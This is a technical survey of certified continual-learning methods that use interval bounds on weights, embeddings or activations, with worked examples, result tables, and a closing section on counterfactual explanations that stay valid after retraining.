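Continual learning means training one network on a sequence of tasks, usually without keeping the data from earlier ones. The old data may be too sensitive to store, or retraining on all the data may take too much compute. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) describes as a dramatic drop in performance on earlier tasks after an update on new data. The loss on the new data doesn't depend on the old examples, so gradient descent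 can overwrite the weights that handled them.

Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias distinguish three settings in *Three types of incremental learning* (2022). Suppose a network learns handwritten digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on.

- In task-incremental learning, each test image comes with the name of its pair, and the network only chooses between two digits.
- In domain-incremental learning, the question stays the same while the inputs change. The network might decide whether a digit is odd or even, without knowing which pair it comes from.
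- In class-incremental learning, the network chooses among all the digits seen so far, including digits that never appeared together in training.

Two standard methods add a penalty to the loss. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how much each weight matters to the old tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in the network's outputs on the new task's data. Both reduce forgetting, but neither guarantees an upper bound on it.

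### Nested weight boxes

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) replaces the penalty with a hard limit. After each task, its algorithm, InterContiNet, looks for a weight box in which accuracy on that task provably stays above a chosen level. Each new task's box must lie inside the previous one, so any network in the latest box also lies in all the earlier ones.

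InterContiNet gives each weight a centre and a radius, and the network in use has its weights at the centres. Training on a task has two phases. In the first, only the centres move, and they reduce the ordinary loss on the new data. If the previous task left a weight with centre c* and radius r*, the new centre is

c = c* + r* · tanh(μ),

and training adjusts μ. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the centre can't leave the old interval, so the method needs no separate step to project it back.

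In the second phase, the centres stay fixed. Each radius starts at almost the largest value that fits inside the old interval, then shrinks to reduce the worst-case loss. IBP computes this loss from the lower bound of the correct class's score and the upper bounds of the other classes' scores. The phase stops once the certified accuracy exceeds a set fraction of the network's current accuracy. Without this rule, the radii would shrink towards zero, because shrinking the interval to a single point minimises the worst-case loss.

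Suppose the first task leaves a weight with the interval [0.4, 1.0], and the second task moves the interval's centre from 0.7 to 0.85. The widest interval around 0.85 that fits inside the old one is [0.7, 1.0]. If the second phase shrinks the radius from 0.15 to 0.1, the third task must keep this weight within [0.75, 0.95]. Moving the centre halfway to the edge at least halves the interval's width. If this happens in every task after the first, the interval has at most a sixteenth of its original width after five tasks, and at most about two millionths after 20.

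In one run on Fashion-MNIST, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on the first task. With the fraction set to 95%, every network in the box must classify at least 0.95 × 95.3% ≈ 90.5% of that task's training examples correctly. Later networks can't fall below this level, whatever the later tasks are, because the worst case over a smaller set of networks can't be worse than over a larger one. (The paper's theorem prints this inequality the wrong way round, but its proof relies on the correct fact.)

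The published algorithm doesn't always reach the chosen level of certified accuracy. It estimates both accuracies from running averages over the last few batches, and its second phase stops after a set maximum number of passes through the data, even if the certified accuracy is still too low. A user therefore needs one more IBP calculation over the whole training set to know the certified accuracy.

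InterContiNet stores two numbers per weight between tasks, as one version of EWC does, and needs IBP only in the second phase. It can't use batch normalization, a common layer that rescales activations using running statistics. Later training changes these statistics unpredictably, so IBP can't bound their effect.

### What boxes make easy and what they exclude

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, analyse the problem without restricting the safe weights to boxes. Each task has a set of weights that perform well enough, and this set can have any shape. To avoid forgetting, the weights after each task must lie in the intersection of all the sets so far. Deciding whether the sets share a point is generally NP-complete, so an algorithm that always found such weights would solve an NP-hard problem. They also prove that such an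 algorithm would need perfect memory, meaning that it keeps enough information to reconstruct every past constraint. They use this to explain why methods that store old examples tend to do better than methods that use penalties.

For each weight, the intersection of two boxes runs from the larger of the lower ends to the smaller of the upper ends. The intersection is empty only if, for some weight, that lower end exceeds that upper end. Computing this for a network with a million weights takes a few million comparisons. Wołczyk and colleagues therefore describe their method as reducing an NP-hard problem to polynomial time.

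But the polynomial-time problem is different. The formal theorem assumes that suitable boxes already exist, and nested boxes can exclude weights that solve every task. For example, suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The first task is to output 0 for the input (1, −1), and the second is to output 3 for (1, 1), both to within 0.1. The weights (1.5, 1.5) solve both tasks.

Suppose training on the first task ends at (1, 1). The safe weights form a diagonal strip where w₁ and w₂ differ by at most 0.1, but a box's sides are parallel to the axes, so only a small box fits inside the strip. If both weights have the same radius, that radius can be at most 0.05. Outputs on the second task then range from 1.9 to 2.1, and the model can't learn it. Unequal radii don't help, since any box containing both (1, 1) and (1.5, 1.5) also contains (1.5, 1), which outputs 0.5 on the first task.

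The restriction makes new tasks harder to learn but does not weaken the protection of old ones. Wołczyk and colleagues consider convex polytopes, which could follow the strip, but conclude that training with them would still be intractable.

### HINT: intervals on a task embedding

In a network with half a million weights, InterContiNet has to manage half a million intervals. Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues (2024), in *HINT*, argue that this makes training difficult and limits the method to simple networks and datasets. They move the intervals into a much smaller space by using a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, called the target network.

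The hypernetwork takes as input a task embedding, a short list of numbers that identifies a task. Training adjusts the embedding and the hypernetwork together. An earlier method, HNET, gives each task a single embedding, whereas HINT gives it a box of embeddings. IBP carries this box through the hypernetwork, whose weights are exact, and produces an interval for every weight of the target network. A second round of IBP carries the training examples through the target network. For digit pairs, the target network has nearly half a million weights, while an embedding has 24 to 72 numbers.

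The loss combines the ordinary loss at the centre with the worst-case loss. The share of the worst-case loss starts at zero and grows slowly. For digit pairs, where training takes 2,000 steps, it never exceeds a tenth.

HINT can also produce a single network for all tasks if the boxes of embeddings overlap. For an embedding with M numbers, the method centres each interval at (γ/M) · cos(a), where a is trained, and gives it the radius γ/M. The cosine lies between −1 and 1, so every interval contains zero and the boxes all share at least that point. The centre of the shared region is called the universal embedding. The hypernetwork turns this embedding into one set of weights, and the user can then discard the hypernetwork.

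### The guarantee that remains

InterContiNet restricts the weights directly. In HINT, the old embeddings stay fixed, but the hypernetwork keeps changing, and each change alters the weights it produces from them. A penalty discourages this by comparing the hypernetwork's present and earlier outputs for each old task at three points: the centre of the box, the corner where every number is lowest and the corner where every number is highest. A box in 24 dimensions has nearly 17 million corners, but Krukowski and colleagues argue that three points suffice because the boxes of weights tend to be small. Even at those three points, the penalty doesn't guarantee that the output stays the same.

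HINT's non-forgetting theorem assumes that, after all training has ended, every embedding in a task's box still makes the final hypernetwork produce a network that fits that task's data. Every embedding in the shared region then produces a network that fits all the tasks, because that region lies inside every box. But the theorem assumes, rather than proves, that the old tasks survived the later changes to the hypernetwork, which is what a user wants to know.

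Krukowski and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only while the penalty remains effective. The penalty weakened in their test with 100 tasks, each of which shuffles the pixels of MNIST digits differently. Training on later tasks noticeably reduced accuracy on earlier ones, though it stayed above the level of random guessing.

A stronger guarantee would be possible without old data. After each task, the user could store the box of target weights and its certified accuracy, then check after the last task whether the final weights lie in every stored box. HINT's training procedure doesn't include this check, and the final weights might well fail it.

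For convolutional networks, even the assumption is hard to verify, because HINT doesn't propagate full intervals through them. It runs the target network twice, once with every weight at its lower bound and once with every weight at its upper bound, and uses the range between the two outputs. On the six-weight network from the first worked example, with every weight uncertain by 0.2, the two runs give 0.64 and 1.84. The output therefore appears to be always positive, but it can be as low as −0.8. Krukowski and colleagues prove that their range always lies inside the IBP range, but a certificate needs a range that contains every possible output.

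Only the domain-incremental experiments use the single network. In the other two settings, the boxes don't have to overlap, and each task has its own weights. When the task is unknown, HINT picks the task whose network makes the most confident prediction. The theorem doesn't cover mistakes in this choice.

### Measured accuracy

The table shows average test accuracy over five two-class tasks after the network has learned all of them. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent forgetting, and joint training uses the data from all tasks at once.

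| Dataset and setting | Ordinary training | EWC | LwF | InterContiNet | HINT | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, task | 96.3% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 98.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| MNIST, domain | 64.6% | 76.9% | 82.8% | 77.8% | 79.3% | 99.0% |
| MNIST, class | 19.0% | 18.9% | 49.4% | 40.7% | 55.4% | 98.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, task | 92.2% | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.4% | – | 98.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, domain | 82.8% | 92.1% | 88.6% | 92.7% | – | 96.4% |
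| Fashion-MNIST, class | 19.9% | 19.9% | 39.5% | 35.1% | – | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-10, task | 64.7% | 67.3% | 93.0% | 72.6% | 90.9% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10, domain | 69.2% | 70.3% | 77.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10, class | 15.6% | 11.8% | 13.9% | 19.1% | 24.2% | 82.7% |

InterContiNet is roughly as accurate as EWC in most comparisons, and much more accurate in the class-incremental setting on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In that setting, EWC and ordinary training score about 20%, the score of a network that recognises only the last two of ten classes. On Fashion-MNIST in the domain-incremental setting, a plain penalty on moving away from the old weights does as well as InterContiNet. LwF does far better than InterContiNet on CIFAR-10 when the task is known, and Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that constraining a network's outputs may work better there than constraining its weights.

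HINT has higher average accuracy than InterContiNet wherever both have results. On CIFAR-100, split into 20 tasks of five classes, HINT averaged 79.2% and InterContiNet 42.0%. But HINT's convolutional networks used batch normalization and InterContiNet's couldn't, so the intervals may not be the reason for the difference. HINT's class-incremental figures are also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives different values, 78.8% for MNIST and 72.9% for CIFAR-10.

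Most of HINT's accuracy seems to come from its hypernetwork, since HNET, which uses a hypernetwork without intervals, scored about as well as HINT or better. With known tasks, HNET scored 99.79% on the digit pairs and HINT 99.75%. On ten tasks with shuffled pixels, HNET scored 97.6% and HINT 97.8%. In the class-incremental setting on digit pairs, HNET scored 69.5% and HINT 55.4%.

HINT reached 77.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 split into ten known tasks, compared with 72.8% for EWC. But its single network for all tasks reached only about 14% on CIFAR-100 split into five tasks of 20 classes, where random guessing gives 5%.

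### Guaranteed accuracy

The percentages in the table are not guarantees. InterContiNet's guarantee depends on the threshold, which is the fraction of current accuracy that the second phase must certify. The next table shows the highest certified accuracy this rule can require, which equals the threshold and applies when the network starts with perfect accuracy on the task.

| Dataset and setting | Certified accuracy demanded, at most | Guessing | Measured average |
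|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, task | 90% | 50% | 98.9% |
| MNIST, domain | 80% | 50% | 77.8% |
| MNIST, class | 80% | 10% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, task | 10% | 50% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, domain | 10% | 50% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-10, class | 10% | 10% | 19.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks, task | 5% | 20% | 42.0% |

The guarantee is substantial on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the rule requires accuracy no better than guessing, so these experiments show that InterContiNet works as a training method but not that it produces useful certificates. A narrow box may certify more than the rule requires.

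The CIFAR-10 settings suggest why the thresholds are so low. In two of the three experiments, the learning rates for the radii were 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰, whereas on MNIST they were between 1 and 1,000. Such small rates make sense only if the worst-case loss had enormous gradients, as one would expect when IBP's bounds become extremely loose in a deeper network.

The thresholds also help distinguish forgetting from failure to learn. In the class-incremental MNIST experiment, a network that met the 80% threshold could lose at most a fifth of its accuracy on any task. A final average of 40.7% therefore means it averaged at most about 51% immediately after learning each task, assuming similar accuracy on training and test images. InterContiNet remembers the early pairs of digits but can't properly learn the later ones, whereas an ordinary network learns each new pair and forgets the previous ones.

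A network can show little forgetting in tests even when its guarantee is weak. In one Fashion-MNIST run with a threshold of only 5%, accuracy on the first task stayed above 90%. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* identifies conditions under which plain gradient descent forgets arbitrarily little. Accuracy like this could still fall with the next task, as Wołczyk and colleagues point out about their own run.

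InterContiNet's guarantee covers only the training examples of each old task, not unseen data, even from the same distribution. HINT's theorem likewise covers only the observations used in the tasks. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add a correction for unseen data. They also search for the largest safe box instead of accepting any valid one, partly because they found that InterContiNet's intervals tend to collapse.

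### Intervals on activations

The more recent *InTAct* (Krukowski, Helm and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, puts intervals on activations instead of weights. After each task, the method records the range of each input to a layer, leaving out the top and bottom 5% of values. During later training, it penalises changes in the layer's output over the box formed by these ranges. If the layer's weights change by ΔW and its biases by Δb, its output for an input z changes by ΔW z + Δb. ΔW and Δb are known exactly during training, so there is no bilinear term, and interval arithmetic gives the exact range of each output's change.

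This allows weight changes that a weight box would rule out. In the two-weight example, moving from (1, 1) to (1.5, 1.5) changes the output by 0.5(x₁ + x₂). If the first task's inputs lie within 0.1 of (1, −1), the output changes by at most 0.1, and the model can learn the second task.

However, the guarantee covers much less of the network, since it applies only to the linear layers of the final classifier, each separately. A vision transformer with frozen weights feeds the classifier, but trainable prompts (extra vectors inserted into its layers) still alter its output, and only further penalties discourage this. Extending the intervals through the transformer would make the bounds too loose because IBP's slack grows with depth. *BARRIER* (2026), which adapts InTAct to removing concepts from trained models, calls this growth the wrapping effect.

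InTAct's bound also limits only the change since the previous task, so changes can add up over a long sequence. Nested boxes prevent this because every later network must still lie in the first box.

On four sequences of image domains, InTAct averaged 71.9% accuracy, compared with 55.5% for EWC and 61.6% for LwF. Most of that lead comes from KA-Prompt, the existing method that InTAct was added to, because KA-Prompt scored 71.3% by itself. Adding InTAct to three other prompt-based methods raised accuracy by 4 to 13 percentage points. In a test with one of these methods, removing the interval penalty reduced accuracy from 74.2% to 70.8%.

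*SHIELD* (2025) keeps the hypernetwork but puts the intervals on the target network's inputs, to protect each task against small adversarial changes. To prevent forgetting, it penalizes changes to the hypernetwork's outputs for earlier tasks.

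## Certifying in advance that any later update is safe

InterContiNet stops at the first weight box that meets its accuracy threshold, even if a much larger box would meet it too. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead take a finished model, trained by any method, and search for the largest box around its weights in which a chosen requirement provably holds. The requirement then still holds after an update with any data and any algorithm, as long as the weights stay in the box.

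### Locally invariant domains

The requirement uses a function φ(θ, x, y), which scores a network with weights θ on an input x with label y. Lower scores are better. In the experiments φ is the error, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. Given a limit δ, a locally invariant domain (LID) is a connected set T of weights that contains the current weights and satisfies

E[ φ(θ′, x, y) ] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T,

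where E is the average over the distribution that the task's data come from. If δ is 0.1, every network in T has an accuracy of at least 90% on the task, including on examples nobody has collected yet.

To make an update safe, the owner replaces the new weights with the nearest point in T. For a box, this projection treats each weight separately. If a weight's interval is [0.15, 0.65] and training moves the weight to 0.9, the projection sets it to 0.65. The resulting network lies in T and therefore meets the requirement however training produced its weights, so even an attacker who picks all the new data can't push the error on the old task above δ. A single projection at the end would be enough for safety, but Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues project after every gradient step so that training can adjust the other weights to make up for the ones at their limits.

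A company that publishes a model could let customers fine-tune the model within the box and check each customer's version by comparing every weight with its interval, without running any tests. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also mention US Food and Drug Administration guidance that allows planned updates to medical devices if the manufacturer can show in advance that the updates are safe. But the certificate doesn't prevent a customer who has the weights from skipping the projection and moving them out of the box.

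The definition guarantees nothing about the new task. The current model by itself is an LID, but a useless one because it allows no updates. The method maximises the domain's size because the best loss a domain allows on a new task can't be worse than that of a smaller domain inside it. For a sequence of tasks, the method computes a box after each task and trains on the next task within the intersection of all the boxes so far.

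### Searching for the largest box

Finding the largest LID of any shape is intractable, so the method considers only boxes. The theory also allows zonotopes, which could follow a diagonal strip of safe weights. IBP gives an upper bound on the error for each example, and the search maximises the size of the box while keeping the average of these bounds at or below δ.

Gradient methods can't use accuracy directly because it changes in jumps. The search therefore uses soft accuracy, the probability that the softmax gives to the correct class, computed from the worst scores in the box. It combines size and constraint in one expression,

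size(α) + λ · (δ − bound(α)),

where α lists the ends of all the intervals and λ ≥ 0 is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price for exceeding the limit. The search alternates between two updates:

- It raises λ if the bound exceeds δ and otherwise lowers it, though never below zero.
- It moves the interval ends in the direction that increases the whole expression, while keeping the current weights inside.

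While λ is low, the box grows. Once the box breaks the limit, λ rises until shrinking the box increases the expression. (The paper prints both updates with the opposite signs, which would shrink the box and raise the price while the limit is met.)

The last box may still break the limit slightly, so a final IBP pass computes the box's certified accuracy, using true accuracy instead of soft accuracy. Only this pass has to be sound, because a poor search can produce a small box or a low certified accuracy but cannot make the certificate false.

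Suppose a model's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both weights are 0.4, and the score must not fall below zero for the input (2, 0.5). The score is 1. If the weights can move by up to r₁ and r₂ in either direction, the score can fall by up to 2r₁ + 0.5r₂, so this sum must not exceed 1. The box of allowed weights with the largest area has r₁ = 0.25 and r₂ = 1. Each weight then accounts for half of the permitted fall. Changing w₂ affects the score a quarter as much as changing w₁, so its interval is four times as wide.

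### From a sample to all future examples

The definition refers to a whole distribution, but the certificate comes from a finite sample, which may happen to be easy. Hoeffding's inequality limits this effect for scores with a known range. With N independent examples and a permitted failure probability of β, the true error exceeds the sample error by at most

√( ln(1/β) / (2N) )

with a probability of at least 1 − β. For 1,000 examples and β = 0.05, this is 0.039. To guarantee 90% accuracy with 95% confidence, the certified accuracy on the sample must therefore be at least 93.9%. The correction is 12.2 percentage points for 100 examples and 1.2 points for 10,000. With a single example it exceeds 100 points, so there is no guarantee at all.

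Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues state the correction for one updated model, but applying it to the box's certified accuracy covers every model in the box at once. Each example either passes or fails the IBP test for the whole box, so the correction is the same however many updates follow, even if someone chooses an update after seeing the sample.

This works only if the sample played no part in choosing the box, because otherwise the search may have fitted the box to those examples. The paper calls for held-out data, but its pseudocode uses one dataset both to train the model and to find the box, so anyone who follows the pseudocode needs a fresh sample for the final certificate. Certifying several boxes on one sample also requires a larger correction. For ten boxes, β is divided by ten, which raises the correction from 3.9 to 5.1 points.

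### Why the largest box is not the most useful

In the two-weight example, suppose the next task needs w₁ to move by 0.4. The largest box allows only 0.25. A box with r₁ = r₂ = 0.4 also meets the requirement and allows the move, although its area is 36% smaller. A weight whose input is always zero in the old task could move without limit, so a search could enlarge the box forever without helping the next task.

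Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues saw a similar pattern in practice. In one search, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that gave the best accuracy on the second task had appeared early. They conclude that the search tends to widen the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output, while keeping the intervals of the decisive weights very narrow.

They therefore stop early and store several boxes along the way, such as one every 20 steps in a 200-step search, each with its own certificate. When training on the next task, the method projects the weights onto the nearest box or onto the one that gives the lowest loss on the current batch. All the boxes contain the original weights, so their union is a connected domain that can have a more complicated shape than a single box.

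Another remedy is to freeze some weights, which leaves the others more room to change. In the example, freezing w₂ lets w₁ move by 0.5. If the owner knows nothing about the next task, the method freezes the weights that matter most to the old task. If the owner has a lookahead buffer, which is a small sample of data resembling the next task, the method can freeze the weights that matter least to the next task. A hospital might have such a sample if it already plans to add another disease to a diagnostic model.

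The table shows the average accuracy on the second task of Split-MNIST (the digit pairs used earlier) when the network must choose among all the digits seen so far. Fisher information and synaptic intelligence both estimate how much each weight matters. Without freezing, the accuracy was 0.20.

| Weights frozen, using lookahead data | Synaptic intelligence | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.35 |
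| 70% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 82.5% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 85% | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Without freezing, the network is less accurate than random guessing among four digits, probably because it is still biased towards the two it learned first. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues noticed this bias in early experiments and reduced it by penalising confident predictions on random noise while the network learned the first task. Freezing without lookahead data raised the accuracy to at most 0.39.

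The large improvement to 0.73 depends on freezing the right share of the weights, and freezing 90% instead of 82.5% loses most of it. Results also varied a lot between the 15 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.18 at the peak. An owner would have to choose the share in advance, perhaps by testing several shares on the lookahead data. A poor choice or an unrepresentative sample makes the box less useful, but the guarantee for the old task still holds.

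### Digits and photographs

The full Split-MNIST experiment used five tasks and a network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer. When the network was told which pair of digits each image came from, all the continual-learning methods did well. In the two harder settings, average accuracy fell as tasks accumulated, and the LID method was about as accurate as EWC and LwF. It retained higher accuracy on the first task than they did when the network had to classify digits as odd or even. Unlike them, it also gave a lower limit on accuracy under any future training.

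The method works considerably better when it keeps old data. When training gets stuck at the edge of the box, it can draw stored examples from each earlier task and compute a new box around the current weights. In the hardest setting, with 15,000 stored images (a quarter of MNIST's training set), it beat A-GEM, an established method that also stores old examples. However, each new box uses only 200 examples per task. At that sample size, the Hoeffding correction is 8.7 points, and every further box adds another chance of error.

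For Split-CIFAR10, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a whole ResNet18 on the first task, then updated only its final classifier on later tasks. The main text describes this classifier as a single linear layer, but the appendix describes it as a small multilayer network. The method was again competitive, and it was consistently more accurate than the alternatives at deciding whether a picture shows an animal. Its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy the other methods achieved. Choosing among all the classes seen so far remained very hard for every method.

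### Comparison with InterContiNet

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* minimizes the worst-case loss over a region while keeping the region above a minimum size, whereas the LID method maximizes the region's size while keeping its worst case acceptable.

In the experiments by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, InterContiNet's certified accuracy was close to its measured accuracy. They take this as a sign that its boxes had collapsed and were too narrow to allow much learning. On Split-CIFAR10, InterContiNet was numerically unstable and sensitive to its settings. They ran every method in their own PyTorch code and don't state whether they reused InterContiNet's published code, so some of its difficulties may come from their implementation or tuning. They left out HINT because it places no hard limits on changes to its hypernetwork.

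Training on two Split-MNIST tasks took 43 seconds with the LID method and 70 seconds with InterContiNet, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training. The one-off search for a box took 13 seconds with LID and 52 with InterContiNet. The rest of LID's procedure, including the projections, added 14 seconds, slightly more than the search, although Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute most of LID's overhead to the search.

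### Classifiers on top of language models

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues left the weights of several such models unchanged, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Voyage-3, and trained a linear layer on top of each to recognise hate speech in the Jigsaw dataset of online comments. They then computed boxes for that layer and kept its updates within those boxes while training it on each of five other hate-speech datasets.

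The box sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new dataset, but the certificates often guaranteed that the classifier would keep much of its accuracy on Jigsaw. A second experiment, which classified the sentiment of texts in eight languages as negative, neutral or positive, had similar results. Lookahead data never worsened the results in either experiment, while freezing weights without it made little difference.

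The comparison with EWC in the hate-speech experiment is less informative than it looks, because the baseline for every embedding model is EWC on M2-BERT. If the LID method does better on text-embedding-3-large, the reason may be the better embeddings.

IBP gives exact bounds for each text with these classifiers, because the embeddings are fixed numbers and each weight appears only once in a score. The only looseness comes from averaging over texts that have different worst-case weights. The finite-sample correction is larger when one class is rare, because the requirement is macro accuracy, the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless comments. If only 100 of 1,000 comments are hateful, the correction rises from 3.9 to about 6.5 points.

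Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe these results as evidence that formal guarantees against forgetting or loss of alignment are possible in systems built on language models. But the certificate covers only how accurately a layer of a few thousand weights sorts texts from one distribution, not the language model underneath or any text a model writes. If the provider replaces the embedding model, the classifier receives different inputs and the certificate no longer applies.

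Fine-tuning that weakens a language model's safety training changes weights in many layers, and IBP's bounds are loose for such changes. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect that in a deep network the search would effectively freeze the early layers, again limiting updates mostly to the last layers.

It's also unclear which weights an owner should freeze. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) examines four methods for locating the parts of a language model responsible for safe behaviour. The parts these methods identified overlapped little from one dataset to another. A certificate for a given box is valid however its designer chose the frozen weights, but this finding suggests that a box built to preserve safe answers to one set of prompts may not protect the answers to another.

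### Agents that must avoid known dangers

Reinforcement learning trains a network, called a policy, to choose actions that earn rewards. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) computes LIDs for policies in small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross a grid without falling into a hole. The holes then move, and the aim is to learn the new map without forgetting how to avoid the old holes.

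The user first lists every state in which some action is dangerous. The policy gives each action a probability, and the agent takes the most probable one. If k actions are safe and their probabilities add up to more than k/(k + 1), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(k + 1), while the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the agent picks a safe one. If three of four actions are safe, for example, their probabilities must add up to more than 75%. The test is sound but incomplete. A policy that gives the only safe action 40% and two unsafe ones 30% each picks the safe action but fails the test.

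The box search keeps this total above the threshold in every listed state. It uses no sampling, so the guarantee needs no Hoeffding correction. The table shows results from ten runs on a four-by-four grid after the policy adapted to the new map.

| Method | No fall on the old map | Goal reached on the old map | Goal reached on the new map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
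| EWC | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| SafeAdapt | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The certificate doesn't cover reaching the goal, and in one run SafeAdapt's agent avoided the old holes but no longer reached the goal. On grids of up to eight by eight, it stayed perfectly safe on the old map and did slightly worse on the new one. Frozen Lake may be an easy case because the policy's input includes which map the agent is on. If that input is zero for the old map, the weights on it can change without affecting the certificate. But SafeAdapt also matched ordinary training on the new task in a second game, where the agent collects apples and avoids poisoned ones, and the policy's input doesn't include which task it is.

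The certificate covers only the old dangers, so the agent can still fall into new holes while it learns. It also doesn't apply if the agent picks actions at random according to their probabilities. Anisimov and colleagues' method also requires a complete list of dangerous states, which limits it to environments with finitely many states and rules out, for example, a robot with continuous sensor readings.

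## Explanations that stay valid when a model is retrained

Suppose a lender rejects a loan application and tells the applicant that the model would have approved it with $5,000 more income. This is a counterfactual explanation, a version of the input changed as little as possible to get the opposite decision. If the lender retrains the model while the applicant works towards the higher income, the new model may reject the improved application too.

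The closest counterfactual is the nearest input that reverses a decision. It lies just across the boundary between rejection and approval, so a slight shift in the boundary can make advice based on it wrong. Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, tested this on HELOC, a dataset of applications for home equity credit. They trained 50 new networks that differed only in their random starting weights. On average, 39% of the closest counterfactuals remained valid for the new networks, or 14% when they measured closeness by Euclidean distance.

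### Plausible model shifts and Δ-robustness

Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2023), in *Formalising the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks*, proposed proving that a counterfactual survives every small change to the model. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, extended the method to more than two classes and improved the search algorithms. They call a change from parameters θ to θ′ a plausible model shift if the architecture stays the same and

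‖θ − θ′‖_p ≤ δ.

The experiments use p = ∞, which means that no weight or bias moves by more than δ. The interval abstraction of a network replaces every parameter θ_i with the interval [θ_i − δ, θ_i + δ], so it is a weight box of radius δ. For the set Δ of plausible shifts, a counterfactual is Δ-robust when every network in this box gives it the desired class.

Suppose a model's score is −x₁ + x₂, and a positive score means approval. An applicant at (0.5, 0.4) has a score of −0.1 and is rejected. Raising x₂ to 0.6 gives a score of 0.1, so (0.5, 0.6) is a valid counterfactual. But if retraining can change each weight by up to 0.1, the lowest possible score at this point is −1.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.01, so the retrained model may reject it. The point (0.5, 0.7) has a lowest possible score of 0.08, so it is Δ-robust.

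The smallest robust value of x₂ is about 0.61, whereas slightly more than 0.5 is enough for the current model. The applicant therefore needs to raise x₂ by 0.21 instead of 0.10 for the change to be robust.

A stricter version of the definition also requires every network in the box to reject the original application. That holds here, since the highest possible score within the box at (0.5, 0.4) is −0.01. Jiang and colleagues make this condition optional because many uses only need the new point to be approved.

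### Checking a network

For a fixed input, IBP gives the exact worst score of a network with one hidden layer, but its bounds are loose for deeper networks. Jiang and colleagues therefore use a mixed-integer program adapted from the neuron-merging method of Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, which needs no bilinear terms if the values entering each layer are nonnegative. Jiang and colleagues keep the network's inputs nonnegative by scaling every feature to between 0 and 1. The program has one yes-or-no variable per neuron for whether its ReLU is active, and the solver minimises the final score. The counterfactual is Δ-robust if the minimum is at least zero. In a fully connected network, no two neurons share a weight, so each neuron can reach any value in its range regardless of the others' values. The minimum is therefore the true worst score over the box.

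With several classes, the check compares the lowest score of the desired class with the highest score of each other class, computing each score with a separate optimization program. It can reject a counterfactual that is robust, because the lowest and highest scores may come from different networks.

An exact check can take a very long time. Marzari, Leofante and colleagues prove in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) that deciding whether two networks in the box disagree about an input is NP-complete. Their proof turns a logical formula into a network in which choosing certain weights corresponds to setting each variable to true or false. The stronger ∃ℝ-completeness result for weight boxes relies on networks that reuse weights.

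### Searching for robust counterfactuals

The simplest search uses an existing method to find a counterfactual, then tests it for Δ-robustness. If the test fails, the search allows a larger distance and tries again. It can run out of attempts without finding a robust counterfactual.

Robust Nearest-neighbour Counterfactual Explanations (RNCE) instead searches the training data for points that pass the test and returns the one closest to the applicant. It can then move this point towards the applicant in small steps and keep the closest version that still passes. RNCE always succeeds if at least one training point with the desired class is robust. Jiang, Lan and colleagues formulate the search as a robust optimization problem in *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation*.

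The table gives results from Jiang and colleagues for small networks trained on HELOC. Each test used 15 retrained networks. The outlier score compares the density of the data around a counterfactual with the density around its neighbours. A score near 1 means the counterfactual resembles real applications.

| Method | Weight change δ | Valid after retraining | Distance | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
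| Closest counterfactual | – | 22% | 0.014 | 1.40 |
| Closest counterfactual with robustness test | 0.02 | 100% | 0.031 | 1.94 |
| Closest counterfactual with robustness test | 0.04 | 100% | 0.049 | 3.04 |
| Nearest training point | – | 36% | 0.053 | 1.05 |
| RNCE | 0.02 | 100% | 0.083 | 1.04 |
| RNCE | 0.04 | 100% | 0.150 | 1.13 |

Adding the test to the closest-counterfactual search more than doubles the distance at a δ of 0.02 and produces less realistic applications. RNCE's suggestions are realistic because they come from real data, but they require larger changes. Doubling δ to 0.04 increases RNCE's running time for 20 applicants from 33 to 671 seconds.

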